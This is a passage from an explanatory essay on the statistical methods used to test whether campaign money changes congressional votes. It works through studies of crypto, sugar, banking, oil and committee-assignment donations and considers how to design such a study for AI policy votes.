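Counting statistically significant results can also hide enormous differences in their size. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite Stratmann's estimate that a $3,000 contribution from sugar PACs made a yes vote on a 1985 sugar amendment almost certain. The amendment passed 267 to 146, and Stratmann estimated it would have failed 203 to 210 without the industry's money. In a recent study of cryptocurrency votes, $3,000 was associated with an increase of less than a fifth of a percentage point in the chance of a favorable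 vote from a member otherwise equally likely to vote either way.

### Crypto money and House Democrats

That recent study, by Ferguson and colleagues, is one of the closest parallels to AI policy. It covers two bills that the House passed in July 2025. The GENIUS Act set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The Clarity Act covered regulation of other crypto assets. Most House Democrats had opposed crypto-friendly legislation in 2024, but 102 voted for GENIUS and 78 for Clarity. Ferguson and colleagues studied only the 212 Democrats, which ruled out party differences as an explanation.

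They used logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Instead of predicting the chance of a yes vote directly, it predicts the odds, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1, and an 80 percent chance is odds of 4. Their equation is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × Hispanic share + β₂ × high-income share + β₃ × ideology 1 + β₄ × ideology 2 + β₅ × money

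Here p is the chance of a yes vote and ln is the natural logarithm. A one-unit rise in a factor multiplies the odds of a yes vote by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that factor's coefficient. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed.

| One unit of each factor | GENIUS coefficient (p-value) | Clarity coefficient (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
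| 1 point more of the district's residents are Hispanic | 0.028 (0.015) | 0.029 (0.014) |
| 1 point more households have incomes over $200,000 | 0.064 (0.007) | 0.072 (0.002) |
| 0.01 more conservative on the left-right score | 0.099 (under 0.001) | 0.098 (under 0.001) |
| 0.01 higher on the second ideology score | 0.046 (under 0.001) | 0.053 (under 0.001) |
| $1,000 more crypto money | 0.002 (0.008) | 0.001 (0.051) |

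These are the figures in the paper's statistical table. Its main text gives slightly different ones for income and Hispanic share.

The money coefficient of 0.002 looks small because the unit is $1,000. For $100,000, the odds of voting for GENIUS are multiplied by e^0.2, or about 1.22. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 55 percent, and a 10 percent chance to about 12 percent. Because the coefficient is rounded, its actual value could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025, so the 55 percent could be anywhere from about 54 to 56.

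Most Democrats received less than $10,000, and for them the model implies a difference of at most half a percentage point. About a fifth received $100,000 or more. The model implies that receiving $1 million would raise a member's chance from 50 percent to 88 percent. It assumes that each extra $1,000 multiplies the odds by the same number, however much the member has already received, so a few members with very large totals could have a big influence on the coefficient. Refitting the model without those members would show whether the result depends on them.

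Ideology predicts votes much more strongly than donations do. A difference of 0.01 on the left-right score, which runs from about −1 to 1, is associated with the same change in the odds as roughly $50,000 in donations.

Counting significant results can also mislead when a result falls just short of the cut-off. The p-value for Clarity is 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a survey would record an effect of money on GENIUS and none on Clarity. But the same members cast both votes on the same day, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show that money mattered more for one bill than for the other.

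If you pick one Democrat who voted for GENIUS and one who voted against it, the model gives the yes voter the higher predicted chance of voting yes about 90 percent of the time. This doesn't show whether the money changed any votes, since a model can predict well from ideology and from donors' tendency to give to legislators who are already likely to agree with them.

### Does the crypto coefficient measure persuasion?

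Ferguson and colleagues tested several other explanations, including the district's presidential vote, the member's age and margin of victory, and differences between states. None of these mattered, but the researchers acknowledge that variables they didn't examine may matter.

The most important missing variable is probably each member's earlier position on crypto. The House voted on a fairly similar bill in May 2024, and the model doesn't take into account how members voted then. Suppose that, among Democrats with the same ideology scores and similar districts, those who already liked crypto were 25 points more likely to vote for GENIUS. Suppose also that a member with an extra $100,000 was 20 points more likely to be one of them. Selection alone would then produce a gap of:

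0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

That accounts for the entire 5-point difference without any persuasion. These numbers are invented, but they aren't extreme. Adding the 2024 vote to the regression would help, although new members didn't vote in 2024, and earlier donations may already have influenced those who did.

The donation total may also include gifts made after the vote. It covers the 2022 and 2024 election cycles and the 2026 cycle through the end of July 2025, but the House voted on July 17. A later gift could only have affected the vote if the member expected it. Such gifts probably make little difference to a total that covers more than four years, and ending the count on July 16 would exclude them.

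The oldest money is harder to interpret. FTX, a crypto exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, its trading affiliate and a group of straw donors together accounted for roughly half or more of the industry's spending in the 2022 cycle. No member could have voted for GENIUS in the hope of another FTX donation. FTX's money may still have changed the vote through replacement, by helping crypto-friendly candidates win seats, but the regression would combine this effect with persuasion in a single coefficient. The super PAC ads in the total raise the same problem. Separate coefficients for ads and direct gifts would be more informative, as would a separate analysis of members who already held their seats in 2021.

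Controlling for ideology scores may cause an error in the opposite direction. Ferguson and colleagues used scores from the same Congress as the crypto votes, so the controls may remove part of the money's effect. This risk may be greater for the second score, because researchers disagree about what it measures and it could partly reflect issues like crypto that divide a party.

Controlling for ideology scores, even those from an earlier Congress, can hide some of the influence that the researcher is trying to measure. In a study of votes on farm payments, Brooks points out that a legislator's apparent ideology may actually reflect her constituents' views or political and economic pressures.

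Omitting legislators' earlier positions probably makes the money coefficient too high, while the ideology scores may make it too low. The published results don't show which error is larger. The study provides good evidence that crypto money and crypto votes were correlated among otherwise similar Democrats, but only weak evidence that the money changed their votes.

### Money that goes to the party

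The design also assumes that money affects only the legislator who receives it. When Powell asked a former speaker of a state legislature about this assumption, the speaker replied, "That's not how money works." The speaker explained that party leaders would tell their members at a caucus meeting that "our good friends" needed help on a bill. Members who had received nothing from those donors might then also vote as the donors wanted.

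*Either with Us or Against Us* (Selling, 2023) compared companies' donations with votes in Congress, using 5,578 positions that companies had taken on 745 bills. Members were more likely to vote with a company that had given to their own campaigns. But it mattered more whether the company favored their party over the other, even if they had received nothing themselves. Members of the other party became less likely to vote with the company, by almost as much. Selection could explain some of this as well, since companies may favor the party that already agrees with them.

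If money works through parties, comparing recipients with non-recipients in the same party will miss much of its effect. Ferguson and colleagues report that the crypto industry also gave heavily to the Democratic National Committee and to the party's leaders in Congress. Any pressure this put on all House Democrats equally would not appear in the money coefficient.

### Instrumental variables

About a third of the studies in the 2003 survey used instrumental variables to deal with selection and reverse causation. An instrument is something that changes how much money a legislator receives but has no other connection to the vote. A lottery that gave some legislators an extra $20,000 would be ideal, because any later difference in how the winners and losers voted would come from the money or from chance.

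The method has two steps. The researcher first uses the instrument and the controls to predict how much money each legislator would receive. A second regression then compares the votes with these predicted amounts instead of the actual ones. This removes the part of the money that donors gave because of a legislator's opinions, as long as the instrument is unrelated to those opinions. With a simple instrument that divides legislators into two groups, and no other controls, the result is:

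effect of money = difference in votes ÷ difference in money

Real studies don't have a lottery, so researchers have used other instruments. Ansolabehere and colleagues describe two kinds. One is the closeness of the legislator's election, measured by the margin of victory, the opponent's spending and whether there was an opponent, on the reasoning that legislators in close races need more money and try harder to raise it. The other is power within the House, such as being a party leader, chairing a committee, or sitting on the Ways and Means or Energy and Commerce committees. Donors give more to powerful members because those members' support is more valuable.

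Both probably affect votes directly. A member who nearly lost her last election has good reason to vote the way swing voters want, whatever her donors think. Suppose members from close races receive $20,000 more than others and vote for a bill 4 points more often. The formula gives 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 points per $1,000. If 3 of the 4 points came from voter pressure, the true effect is 0.05 points per $1,000, a quarter of the estimate. The error grows when the instrument has little effect on money. If the difference in money were only $2,000, the same 3 points would add 1.5 points per $1,000 to the estimate.

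Using committee power to isolate the effect of donations works no better, especially for technology. Members often seek a committee seat because they or their districts care about the industries it oversees. On the committee, they hear from lobbyists, learn the subject and help write the bills, any of which could change their votes without a donation. Party leaders and committee chairs also have strong reasons to support their party's bills.

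When Ansolabehere and colleagues applied both kinds of instrument to votes scored by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the estimated effect of corporate money in their basic model changed from positive to negative. The original estimate may have been mostly selection, or the instruments may have picked up something other than money. Roscoe and Jenkins found that models that let money and votes influence each other were no more or less likely to produce significant results. They concluded that controlling for ideology was the only effective way to account for donors' tendency to give to legislators who already agree with them. But they showed only that ideology controls change the results more often, and a control can do that by removing selection or by removing part of the real effect.

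## Following the same legislator or district across repeated votes

An ideology score is only a rough guide to what a legislator thinks about one industry. But if she votes on the same question twice, a researcher can check whether her vote changed along with the donations she received.

### How fixed effects work

For legislator i at vote t, the equation is:

vote(i, t) = legislator(i) + b × money(i, t) + year(t) + error(i, t)

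The fixed effect is legislator(i), a separate number for each person. It covers everything about her that stays the same and matters equally at both votes, such as her general view of regulation or the farms in her district. Nobody has to measure any of this, because it disappears when you subtract the first vote from the second:

change in vote = b × change in money + change in year + change in error

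The year term accounts for whatever moved the whole chamber between the votes, such as a new president or pressure from party leaders. Leaving it out can badly bias the estimate. Suppose 100 members vote for a reform that an industry opposes. The industry then gives 50 of them $5,000 more than before and gives the other 50 no more than before. At the second vote, 25 of the first group and 20 of the second vote against the reform. Without a year term, the estimated effect of the money is the first group's entire 50-point fall in support. Adding the term subtracts the second group's 40-point fall, which leaves an estimated effect of only 10 points.

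Fixed effects don't control for changes that affect some members and not others. A member may join the committee that oversees the industry, get new voters when her state redraws its districts, or face a primary challenger who attacks her on the issue. If such a change alters her vote and also leads donors to give her more, her new vote will wrongly appear in the regression as an effect of the money.

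A researcher can also use a fixed effect for each district. This compares the seat with itself, even when someone new holds it.

### Chamber of Commerce scores

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce picks 12 to 20 bills in each Congress and scores House members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. Ansolabehere and colleagues compared these scores with PAC money from 1978 to 1994, using about 3,400 observations. Every version of their regression included year effects. The coefficients are in score points per $10,000:

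| What the regression holds constant | Corporate money | Labor money |
|---|---|---|
| Party, region and the district's partisan leaning | 0.32 | −1.14 |
| Party and everything constant about the district | 0.07 | −0.44 |
| Everything constant about the member | 0.02 | −0.13 |

In the first row, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs is associated with a score about 2 points higher. In the last row, the difference is about a tenth of a point and is not statistically significant. The labor coefficient shrinks in much the same way. Ansolabehere and colleagues found similar patterns in the scores of five other groups, including the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

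Most of the original link between money and scores therefore came from lasting differences between members, as you would expect from selection. But both the scores and the money are broad measures. If a score covers 16 bills, each vote is worth about 6 points. If an industry persuades 10 percent of its recipients to change their votes on the one bill it cares about, the average score across all its recipients moves by only about 0.6 points. Most of the corporate money in the regression also comes from companies with no stake in that bill.

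The published table doesn't give standard errors for the coefficients, so readers can't tell whether the regression could have detected such a small effect. The regression is good evidence that corporate money didn't make members much more pro-business in general, but we can't infer much from it about whether a company can win a single amendment.

### The sugar votes

The federal sugar program keeps American sugar prices high with price supports and limits on imports. An amendment to scale it back failed in the House by 206 to 221 in June 2013, and a similar one failed by 137 to 278 in May 2018. Between the two votes, the industry raised its giving to House incumbents by more than 50 percent, adjusted for inflation.

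Grier and colleagues treated the two amendments as repeated votes on the same question. They counted donations from sugar PACs and from people who worked in the industry, and used a logistic regression with fixed effects. This kind of model estimates the effect of money only from seats where the vote changed, and 93 did. In 53 of them, the same person cast both votes.

| | Turned against reform | Turned toward reform |
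|---|---|---|
| Same member | 47 | 6 |
| New member | 32 | 8 |
| Total | 79 | 14 |

In the district model, the chance of a vote for reform was about 0.75 with no sugar money and about 0.20 with $15,500. That is a large effect for a sum that many campaigns would consider small. Money also had a significant effect in the model limited to the 53 incumbents and in versions that counted only donations made before each vote.

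The fall from 0.75 to 0.20 applies only to seats that switched. Each of these seats has one vote for reform and one against, so their average support is necessarily 0.5. More than 300 other seats did not switch. If no amount of sugar money would have changed their votes, the 55-point effect averages roughly 12 points across the House.

### Was it the money or a swing?

The bigger concern is that 79 of the 93 seats moved in the same direction while sugar donations were rising almost everywhere. If the House turned against reform for some other reason, leaving a year term out of the model could easily make the donations appear responsible.

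House support for the sugar program had shifted before. In February 1996, a plan to phase out the program failed there 208 to 217, according to *Sugar Subsidy* (1996), a page from the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group. LCV's *Sugar "Subsidy"* (1997) records that reformers lost the next year's vote 175 to 253. Donations may have contributed to that shift too, and so may the election between the two votes.

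The article on the 2013 and 2018 votes doesn't mention a control for the year, and its main table doesn't list one. The table does include how long each member had served, which rose by the same amount between the two votes for practically every returning member. Time in office can therefore stand in for a year control in the incumbent model, which is reassuring because the effect of money remained there. It can't do so in the district model, which produced the fall from 0.75 to 0.20, because time in office drops whenever a newcomer replaces a longer-serving member.

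Once the incumbent model accounts for the swing, its estimate depends on how the 47 members who turned against reform differed from the 6 who turned toward it. Six is very few for a model with eight explanatory variables. One sign of the problem is the coefficient of −39.3 for sitting on the agriculture committee, which implies that joining the committee divides the odds of supporting reform by more than a hundred quadrillion. A coefficient that extreme usually means that a variable perfectly predicts a handful of cases.

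The rise in sugar donations to the 47 members also doesn't stand out much. It was about two-thirds, compared with more than 50 percent for incumbents overall.

Another technical question is why the table reports a constant, since conditional logit, the standard method for fixed effects in a logistic regression, does not produce one. Grier and colleagues may instead have added a separate variable for each seat. With only two votes per seat, that makes every coefficient exactly twice as large as conditional logit would. The direction of the effect would be the same, but the modeled fall in support would probably be too steep.

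The data and documentation Grier and colleagues posted online should settle most of this. The most useful check would be to add a variable for 2018 and rerun both models with conditional logit. Running a linear version on every member who voted both times, including those who didn't switch, would also be worthwhile.

A year term still wouldn't separate the effect of donations from that of lobbying aimed at particular members. In 2013, the candy companies, which want cheaper sugar, reported spending nearly as much on lobbying as the sugar industry. By 2018, the sugar industry was spending almost twice as much. If sugar lobbyists focused on the members who received more money, the regression would attribute the effect of their lobbying to the donations.

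### Persuasion and replacement in the same estimate

In 32 of the switching seats, a supporter of reform had left and the new member voted against it. The new member belonged to the same party as their predecessor in 29 of these cases, and sugar money to the 32 seats rose by around 300 percent.

The industry may have persuaded the newcomers, helped them win their seats, or given them money because they already supported the sugar program. District effects can't separate these explanations because they hold the district constant while the member changes, so the estimate combines persuasion, replacement, and some selection of the new members. A researcher who wants to measure persuasion should use member effects and report the seats with new members separately.

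### Two studies of banking votes

Stratmann (2002), in *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?*, used a similar design to study the House's 1991 and 1998 votes on repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. When donations to a member changed, the member's vote tended to change as the donors wanted. Junior members responded more than senior ones, which may help explain why the sugar industry increased its giving most in seats with new members. Donations from competing groups partly offset each other.

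The sugar study could leave out opposing donations because there were so few. The three largest candy companies gave House incumbents $152,900 in 2018, while the sugar industry gave $5.2 million. A study of AI votes would have to include opposing donations.

However, donors changed their positions during the seven years between the votes. Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2020) report in *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?* that the securities industry's trade association changed its position on Glass-Steagall in 1996. A contribution from an investment bank could therefore have favored opposite sides at the two votes.

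Their own study followed House Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, through five later votes on weakening it or limiting regulation more generally. This rules out one simple form of selection, since everyone in the sample had already voted against the banks once.

| Vote | Democrats who sided with the banks | Donations counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 36 of 120 | 2012 election plus 2013 |
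| February 2014 | 3 of 121 | 2012 election plus 2013 |
| June 2014 | 17 of 119 | 2013–14 cycle |
| December 2014 | 32 of 124 | 2013–14 cycle |
| January 2015 | 3 of 104 | 2013–14 cycle |

Every $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with 13.9 percent higher odds of siding with the banks. For a member with a 26 percent chance of doing so, about the average in December 2014, that is an increase to roughly 28 percent. An extra $300,000 would raise the chance to about 34 percent.

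Ferguson and colleagues call this a fixed effects design, but the model in their appendix uses a random effect for each member. Using a random effect means assuming that members' underlying sympathy for the banks is unrelated to how much money they receive. If donors give more to members who already sympathize with the banks, that assumption is false and the estimate still includes some of this selection.

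The donation data make this worse because each member has only two totals, one for the first two votes and one for the last three. A member who sided with the banks in October 2013 and against them in February 2014 had the same recorded money both times. Most of the evidence about money must therefore come from comparing different Democrats, which is the weakness repeated votes are supposed to fix.

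The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a related objection to an earlier version of the study in *Incentives Matter (Congress and Wall Street edition)* (2017). He suggested that the Democrats who switched may have been closer to the middle all along, and so more likely to move when political conditions changed. Ferguson replied that the study controls for conservatism, and that Democrats who secretly favored Wall Street would have sided with it on all the later votes, which they did not.

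The second reply isn't very convincing. A Democrat who is mildly sympathetic to banks might support them on a technical bill about derivatives and oppose them on a more sweeping one, with or without donations. A better test would use true fixed effects, counting each member's donations up to the day of each vote.

### What happens when members retire

In all these studies, donors may have given more to members who were already changing their minds. To rule this out, a researcher needs a case where donations changed for a reason unrelated to the vote. Retirement is a promising one, because donors have little reason to fund a campaign that won't take place.

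In *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?* (1997), Bronars and Lott studied 661 House members who served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990, 91 of whom retired. If the retiring members had been voting against their own views to keep donors happy, their votes should have moved away from the donors' positions in their final term.

Among retiring members who had received labor money, the average fell from $20,200 to $3,300 in 1982 dollars. Corporate money fell from $34,700 to $5,600. But their votes barely changed. If labor money had been buying votes, retirees who lost more than half of it should have moved away from the unions. Instead, they moved 0.14 points toward them on the AFL-CIO's 100-point score, a change far too small to be statistically significant.

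The standard error of that figure is 2.58 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 7 points. Some AFL-CIO scores used only 13 votes, which makes each vote worth nearly 8 points. The comparison would therefore usually have missed a change of less than about one vote per retiree. Regressions using total PAC money were more informative. Even the largest estimate implied that the average loss, about $74,000, would move a score by only 1.9 points.

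Most retirees probably knew near the start of their last term that they would leave, which reduces the timing problem. On average, they announced their plans about a year before the election, and an earlier survey suggested that retirees privately decided about eight months before announcing. Adjusting for the announcement date didn't produce consistent evidence of vote buying.

But retirement changes more than donations. Members no longer have to please voters, and some want jobs in the industries they used to oversee. In the Dodd-Frank study, the odds of siding with the banks were almost three times as high for Democrats who left Congress after 2014. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that some were trying to impress future employers. If retiring members vote to win a job instead of donations, their votes may stay the same even though the donations had mattered. Members may also stick to positions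 they first took to attract donors.

### Why narrow issues show more

Ansolabehere and colleagues note that Stratmann's study and Bronars and Lott's study both compared the same members over time but reached opposite conclusions. Grier and colleagues suggest that this kind of disagreement arises because studies of broad measures, such as business PAC money and business groups' scores, tend to find little influence once they include fixed effects, while studies of a single issue with an obvious economic interest tend to find some.

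Dilution probably explains much of this, as in the 16-bill example. Members may also be more willing to bargain over narrow issues, which few voters follow. The one case in which Bronars and Lott found some support for vote buying fits the pattern, because they matched donations from a single national security group with that group's own score.

However, like studies of single votes, these studies tend to cover issues where researchers already suspected that money mattered. The results for sugar and banking therefore show what money may be able to do on a low-profile issue, but not how often it does so.

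### Choosing a pair of technology votes

The votes being compared must be on the same policy question, not just the same technology. In 2006, the House voted on protecting net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. *Fifty Shades of Green* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2017) found that donations from both sides predicted the votes, but it had no earlier vote to compare. Adding a later vote on broadband subsidies wouldn't have helped, because a member can favor one and oppose the other without changing position.

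Both votes should be on the same question, and a yes should mean the same thing each time. This can be hard to judge from a bill's title. The Los Angeles Times' *Banking Issue* (1991) describes a House vote on a section that would have let banks sell securities through affiliates. The American Bankers Association objected to the tighter regulation that came with it, so a yes was not clearly a vote for the banks. Large bills create a similar problem. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > House > Vote 779*, the 1998 banking bill also covered insurance, savings and loan companies and financial privacy, so any of these could have led a member to change her vote.

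For AI, two stand-alone votes on similar preemption clauses would make a good pair to compare, but a stand-alone vote and a vote on a spending bill that contains the same clause would not. Which AI votes have actually been repeated is a separate question.

The donors must also want the same outcome in both votes, and the change in their giving must differ across members. If an AI super PAC's arrival frightens every member equally, the year term will absorb the whole effect. The votes should be close enough together that most members take part in both and districts are not redrawn in between.

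Finally, enough members have to switch their votes, preferably in both directions. Suppose 350 members vote both times, half of them receive more money before the second vote, and 20 percent of them switch, in equal numbers each way. Chance alone would typically make the net shifts in the two halves differ by about 5 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect would be about 13 points. If the money changed the votes of 5 percent of its recipients, or about nine members, the study would usually miss it, even though nine votes could decide a close bill.

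## Using the timing of donations

Most studies of repeated votes add up donations over a year or more, so a check that arrived the week before a vote counts the same as one from the previous spring. But federal filings list the date of each itemized gift, and these dates can rule out some explanations and show which events prompt donors to give.

### How an event study works

An event study lines up cases by their distance from an event instead of by calendar date. For donations, the event might be a floor vote, a committee assignment or the introduction of a bill. The researcher calls the week of the event week 0, adds up the industry's gifts to each legislator in, say, each of the eight weeks before and after it, and picks an earlier, quieter period as the baseline. The equation is:

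gifts(i, t) = legislator(i) + week(t) + Σ b(k) × event(i, t, k) + error(i, t)

Here event(i, t, k) is 1 if week t falls k weeks after legislator i's event, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k are weeks before the event. Each b(k) is the estimated change in weekly gifts from the baseline k weeks after the event. The week term serves the same purpose as the year term in a study of repeated votes.

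This works for committee assignments because only some members change committees at a time. A floor vote affects the whole chamber on the same day, so the equation can't separate the vote's effect from the effects of anything else happening that week. To study a floor vote, the researcher needs a comparison group, such as members with less say over the bill or donors with no stake in it.

Researchers can check whether donations were already rising in the weeks before the event, a pattern called a pre-trend. If an industry's gifts to a future committee member were climbing long before anyone knew about the assignment, something else was probably attracting the money. A rise before a vote is harder to interpret, because donors usually know the vote is coming and may be giving because of it.

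### Payment in advance, reward and attention

Donors might give more around a vote because they are paying for it in advance, rewarding it, or following the legislators involved more closely.

| Process | When gifts rise | Who gets them | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Before the vote | Members whose votes are in doubt | Thanks to members who have already promised their votes |
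| Reward | After the vote | Members who voted the donor's way | The second half of a bargain made before the vote |
| Attention | Before and after | Influential members, however they vote | Either of the others, if most influential members agree with the donor |

Suppose a senator announces her support for a bill on May 1, receives a check on May 10 and votes yes on June 1. The check looks like payment in advance because it came before the vote, but it could also be a reward for the position she had already announced. It is therefore better to compare the dates of donations with the first public sign of a member's position, where there is one, as well as with the vote.

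A donor who wants to buy a vote can't rely on a court to enforce the deal. If the donor pays early, the legislator can take the money and vote the other way. Stratmann (1998), in *The Market for Congressional Votes*, argued that PACs time their gifts to prevent this. They could, for example, hold back some of the money until just before the vote or until after it. A researcher who counts only gifts made before the vote would miss any money paid afterward.

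### Farm subsidies and narrow votes

Stratmann's main evidence came from farm PACs. Magee reports in *Why Do Political Action Committees Give Money to Candidates?* that these PACs' weekly contributions rose around farm subsidy votes, by more than they did around primaries but by less than around the general election. If the PACs had cared only about electing friendly candidates, they would have had little reason to give more around a subsidy vote. Stratmann concluded that they were trying to influence both elections and votes.

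This evidence shows what donors do, but not how legislators respond. It is consistent with PACs trying to buy votes, but also with PACs paying more attention to Congress when their issue comes up.

Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski (2019), in *Vote Buying in the US Congress*, tested whether the timing of gifts was related to the outcomes of votes. They reasoned that a group buying votes would stop once it had a majority, so it should give money around bills that barely pass. They examined all House roll calls from 1990 to 2014 and found far more narrow wins than narrow defeats. Interest groups also gave more in the weeks around narrow wins than around narrow defeats. This difference was already present in the days before the vote, and it came mainly from gifts to members who voted yes.

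House leaders could produce the surplus of narrow wins without donors' help by postponing bills that were about to lose. Matter and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain why donations jump at the same point. But it might explain the jump if leaders wait until enough members have promised their votes and donors thank those members before the vote. The study is good evidence that donors are active around close wins, but it can't show that any particular legislator would otherwise have voted no.

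### Whether oil money follows votes

Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, tested both directions at once. They used a cross-lagged panel, which predicts this cycle's money and votes from the previous cycle's money and votes:

money(now) = a × money(before) + b × score(before)

score(now) = c × score(before) + d × money(before)

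The score is the percentage of a member's votes that the LCV counted as pro-environment. If past votes bring in money, b should be negative, because members with lower scores should receive more from oil and gas companies. If past money changes votes, d should be negative.

The test covered 14 pairs of consecutive election cycles from 1990 to 2018. Lower scores predicted significantly more money in 13 of them. On average, a score 10 points lower predicted an extra $1,700 in the next cycle, and the largest estimate, for 2014 to 2016, was $5,400.

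Donations predicted later votes in only two of the 14 tests. In the stronger of these, $10,000 in donations in 2004 predicted about 1 percentage point more votes against the environment in 2006. The average across all the tests was about a tenth of a percentage point per $10,000, which was barely significant.

The first result describes donors and the second describes legislators. Goldberg and colleagues interpret the first as a reward for voting against environmental protection, but it could also be ordinary selection. Suppose two members each received $10,000 in one cycle, and the one with the lower score gets more in the next. The companies may be rewarding her votes, or they may always have preferred her and delayed one of their donations until the next cycle. The equations can't distinguish the two explanations because they don't include a fixed effect for each member.

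The test of influence also misses any quick effect. A gift in March 2018 and a vote in June 2018 belong to the same cycle, so neither equation uses the gift to predict the vote. The small estimate is a reason to doubt that oil money changes members' general environmental records a cycle later, but it is little evidence about the effect of gifts made in the weeks before a particular vote.

### What happens when a member joins a committee

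Teso (2025), in *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior*, used committee assignments to study personal donations by 401,557 directors and executives at 14,807 US companies from 1999 to 2018. When a member of Congress joined a committee that dealt with a company's issues, the company's directors and executives became 11 percent more likely to donate to that member in a given election cycle.

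The working paper *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?* (2022) shows that selection explained most of the raw link between committee seats and executives' donations. In a given cycle, about 67 of every 100,000 pairings of an executive with a member of Congress led to a donation if the member sat on a relevant committee, compared with about 36 if the member did not. But the executives also favored many of the same members in years when those members were not on the committee. With fixed effects for each pairing, each member in each cycle and each executive in each cycle, the committee seat accounted for only about 4 of the 31 extra donations.

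Executives may donate to members who join a relevant committee only because the seat shows that those members care about the executives' industry. Teso tested this by comparing the two parties, since a seat should reveal about as much about a minority member's interests as a majority member's, but majority members have more power over bills. Executives were 20 percent more likely to donate to majority members on a relevant committee and 74 percent more likely to donate to committee chairs, while the effect for minority members was a precisely estimated zero.

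The timing of donations also supports this interpretation. Donations didn't rise in the cycles before members joined, and they fell when majority members left, by 19 percent in the House and 10 percent in the Senate. But the comparison uses the previous two-year cycle, so it could miss a rise in the last few months before an appointment.

These findings are some of the best evidence that donors give partly to gain influence, and Teso estimates that this motive accounted for about $20 million of the executives' gifts. But the study covers only donors' behavior and doesn't measure any votes, and Teso thinks individual contributions are probably too small to change votes directly. Some executives may also have been building relationships to help their own careers.

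### Donations and later lobbying

If donors give to gain access, the lobbying should come after the gift. Kim, Stuckatz and Wolters Freiheyt (2024), in *Systemic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying*, checked this with more than 75 million federal lobbying and donation records since 1999. They matched firms that had donated to a politician with comparable firms that had never donated to that politician. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

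effect = (donors after − donors before) − (non-donors after − non-donors before)

After a firm donated to a politician, the politician was 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to be involved in bills the firm lobbied on, especially through committee work.

This could happen because the donation persuaded the politician to work on the firm's bills, or because the firm expected that work and donated in advance. An earlier abstract, *Strategic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying*, described the increase as a result of the donations. The published abstract calls it an association and emphasizes that firms give to legislators they expect to be involved.

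The later wording is safer because the outcome depends on the choices of both the politician and the firm. A politician can join a bill that the firm is lobbying on, but the firm can also start lobbying on a bill that the politician already sponsors. The study therefore mainly shows how firms coordinate their donations and lobbying. Involvement in a bill also doesn't imply support for it, since a politician can work on a bill to weaken it.

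### False signals

Donations can cluster around a vote for unrelated reasons. Campaigns push for donations just before each quarterly filing deadline because journalists and rivals treat the totals as a measure of strength. A vote in the last week of June will therefore seem to attract donations even if no donor has heard of the bill.

Elections cause bigger surges. The farm study found that PACs increased their giving more for a general election than for a vote on their own subsidies. Primaries are harder to adjust for because states hold them on different dates, so the researcher should record how far each member is from her primary.

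A donation made near a vote may reflect the donor's usual schedule rather than the vote. Box-Steffensmeier, Radcliffe and Bartels (2005), in *The Incidence and Timing of PAC Contributions to Incumbent U.S. House Members*, studied corporate and labor PACs in the 1993–94 cycle. They found that a PAC's budget and location explained when it gave better than the legislator's influence, ideology or need for money did. Almost all the large PACs had started giving within the first 100 days of the cycle, compared with about 40 percent of the small ones. If a committee votes on an AI bill in March of an odd-numbered year, many large PACs will be giving that month whether or not there is a vote.

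Donors who give at fundraising events may decide to give months before the date on the check. A company may agree in February to attend a breakfast in June, and a leader may later schedule a vote for the same week. These events also tend to take place in Washington while Congress is in session and voting. A dated invitation is better evidence of when the donor decided than the date on the check.

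Finally, leaders choose when to hold votes. If they wait until they have the support to win, members may have changed their positions weeks before the vote. Comparing gifts just before and just after the vote would then miss the period when members changed their positions. The date leaders announced the vote and the date of any earlier vote they canceled are also worth testing as events.

### An example with weekly gifts

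Comparing AI donors with donors from unrelated industries can remove many of these false signals. Suppose a House committee handles an AI bill that is about to reach the floor. In the weeks around the vote, average weekly gifts to each group of members rise above their baselines by these invented amounts:

| Donors | Rise for committee members | Rise for other members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
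| AI | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Unrelated industries | $4,500 | $1,500 | $3,000 |

A headline might say that AI donors gave committee members an extra $6,000 a week around the vote. But they also gave other members an extra $2,000, perhaps because the quarter was ending. That leaves $4,000. Industries with no interest in the bill also favored committee members, by $3,000, which could happen if several of those members held fundraisers that month. The amount specific to AI is:

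($6,000 − $2,000) − ($4,500 − $1,500) = $1,000

This subtraction assumes that, without the AI bill, both sets of donors would have favored committee members by the same extra amount. The assumption is more believable if the unrelated industries normally give about as much as AI donors do, and at similar times.

The $1,000 difference could also be due to chance. To check, the researcher can repeat the calculation for periods with no AI vote. If 12 of 40 periods produce a difference of $1,000 or more, a result this large is ordinary. If none do, the AI donors were probably responding to the bill. Even then, the difference shows that they were interested in the committee's members, not that any member changed her vote.

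### Making the gift the event

To learn about legislators, the researcher has to treat their behavior as the outcome. Stratmann (1995) did this with ten farm votes in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting*. According to *Do Campaign Contributions from Farmers Influence Agricultural Policy?*, he found that gifts from the same election cycle as the vote had a stronger effect than gifts from the previous one. This could be because the influence of money fades, or because donors have better information about how members plan to vote when they make the more recent gifts.

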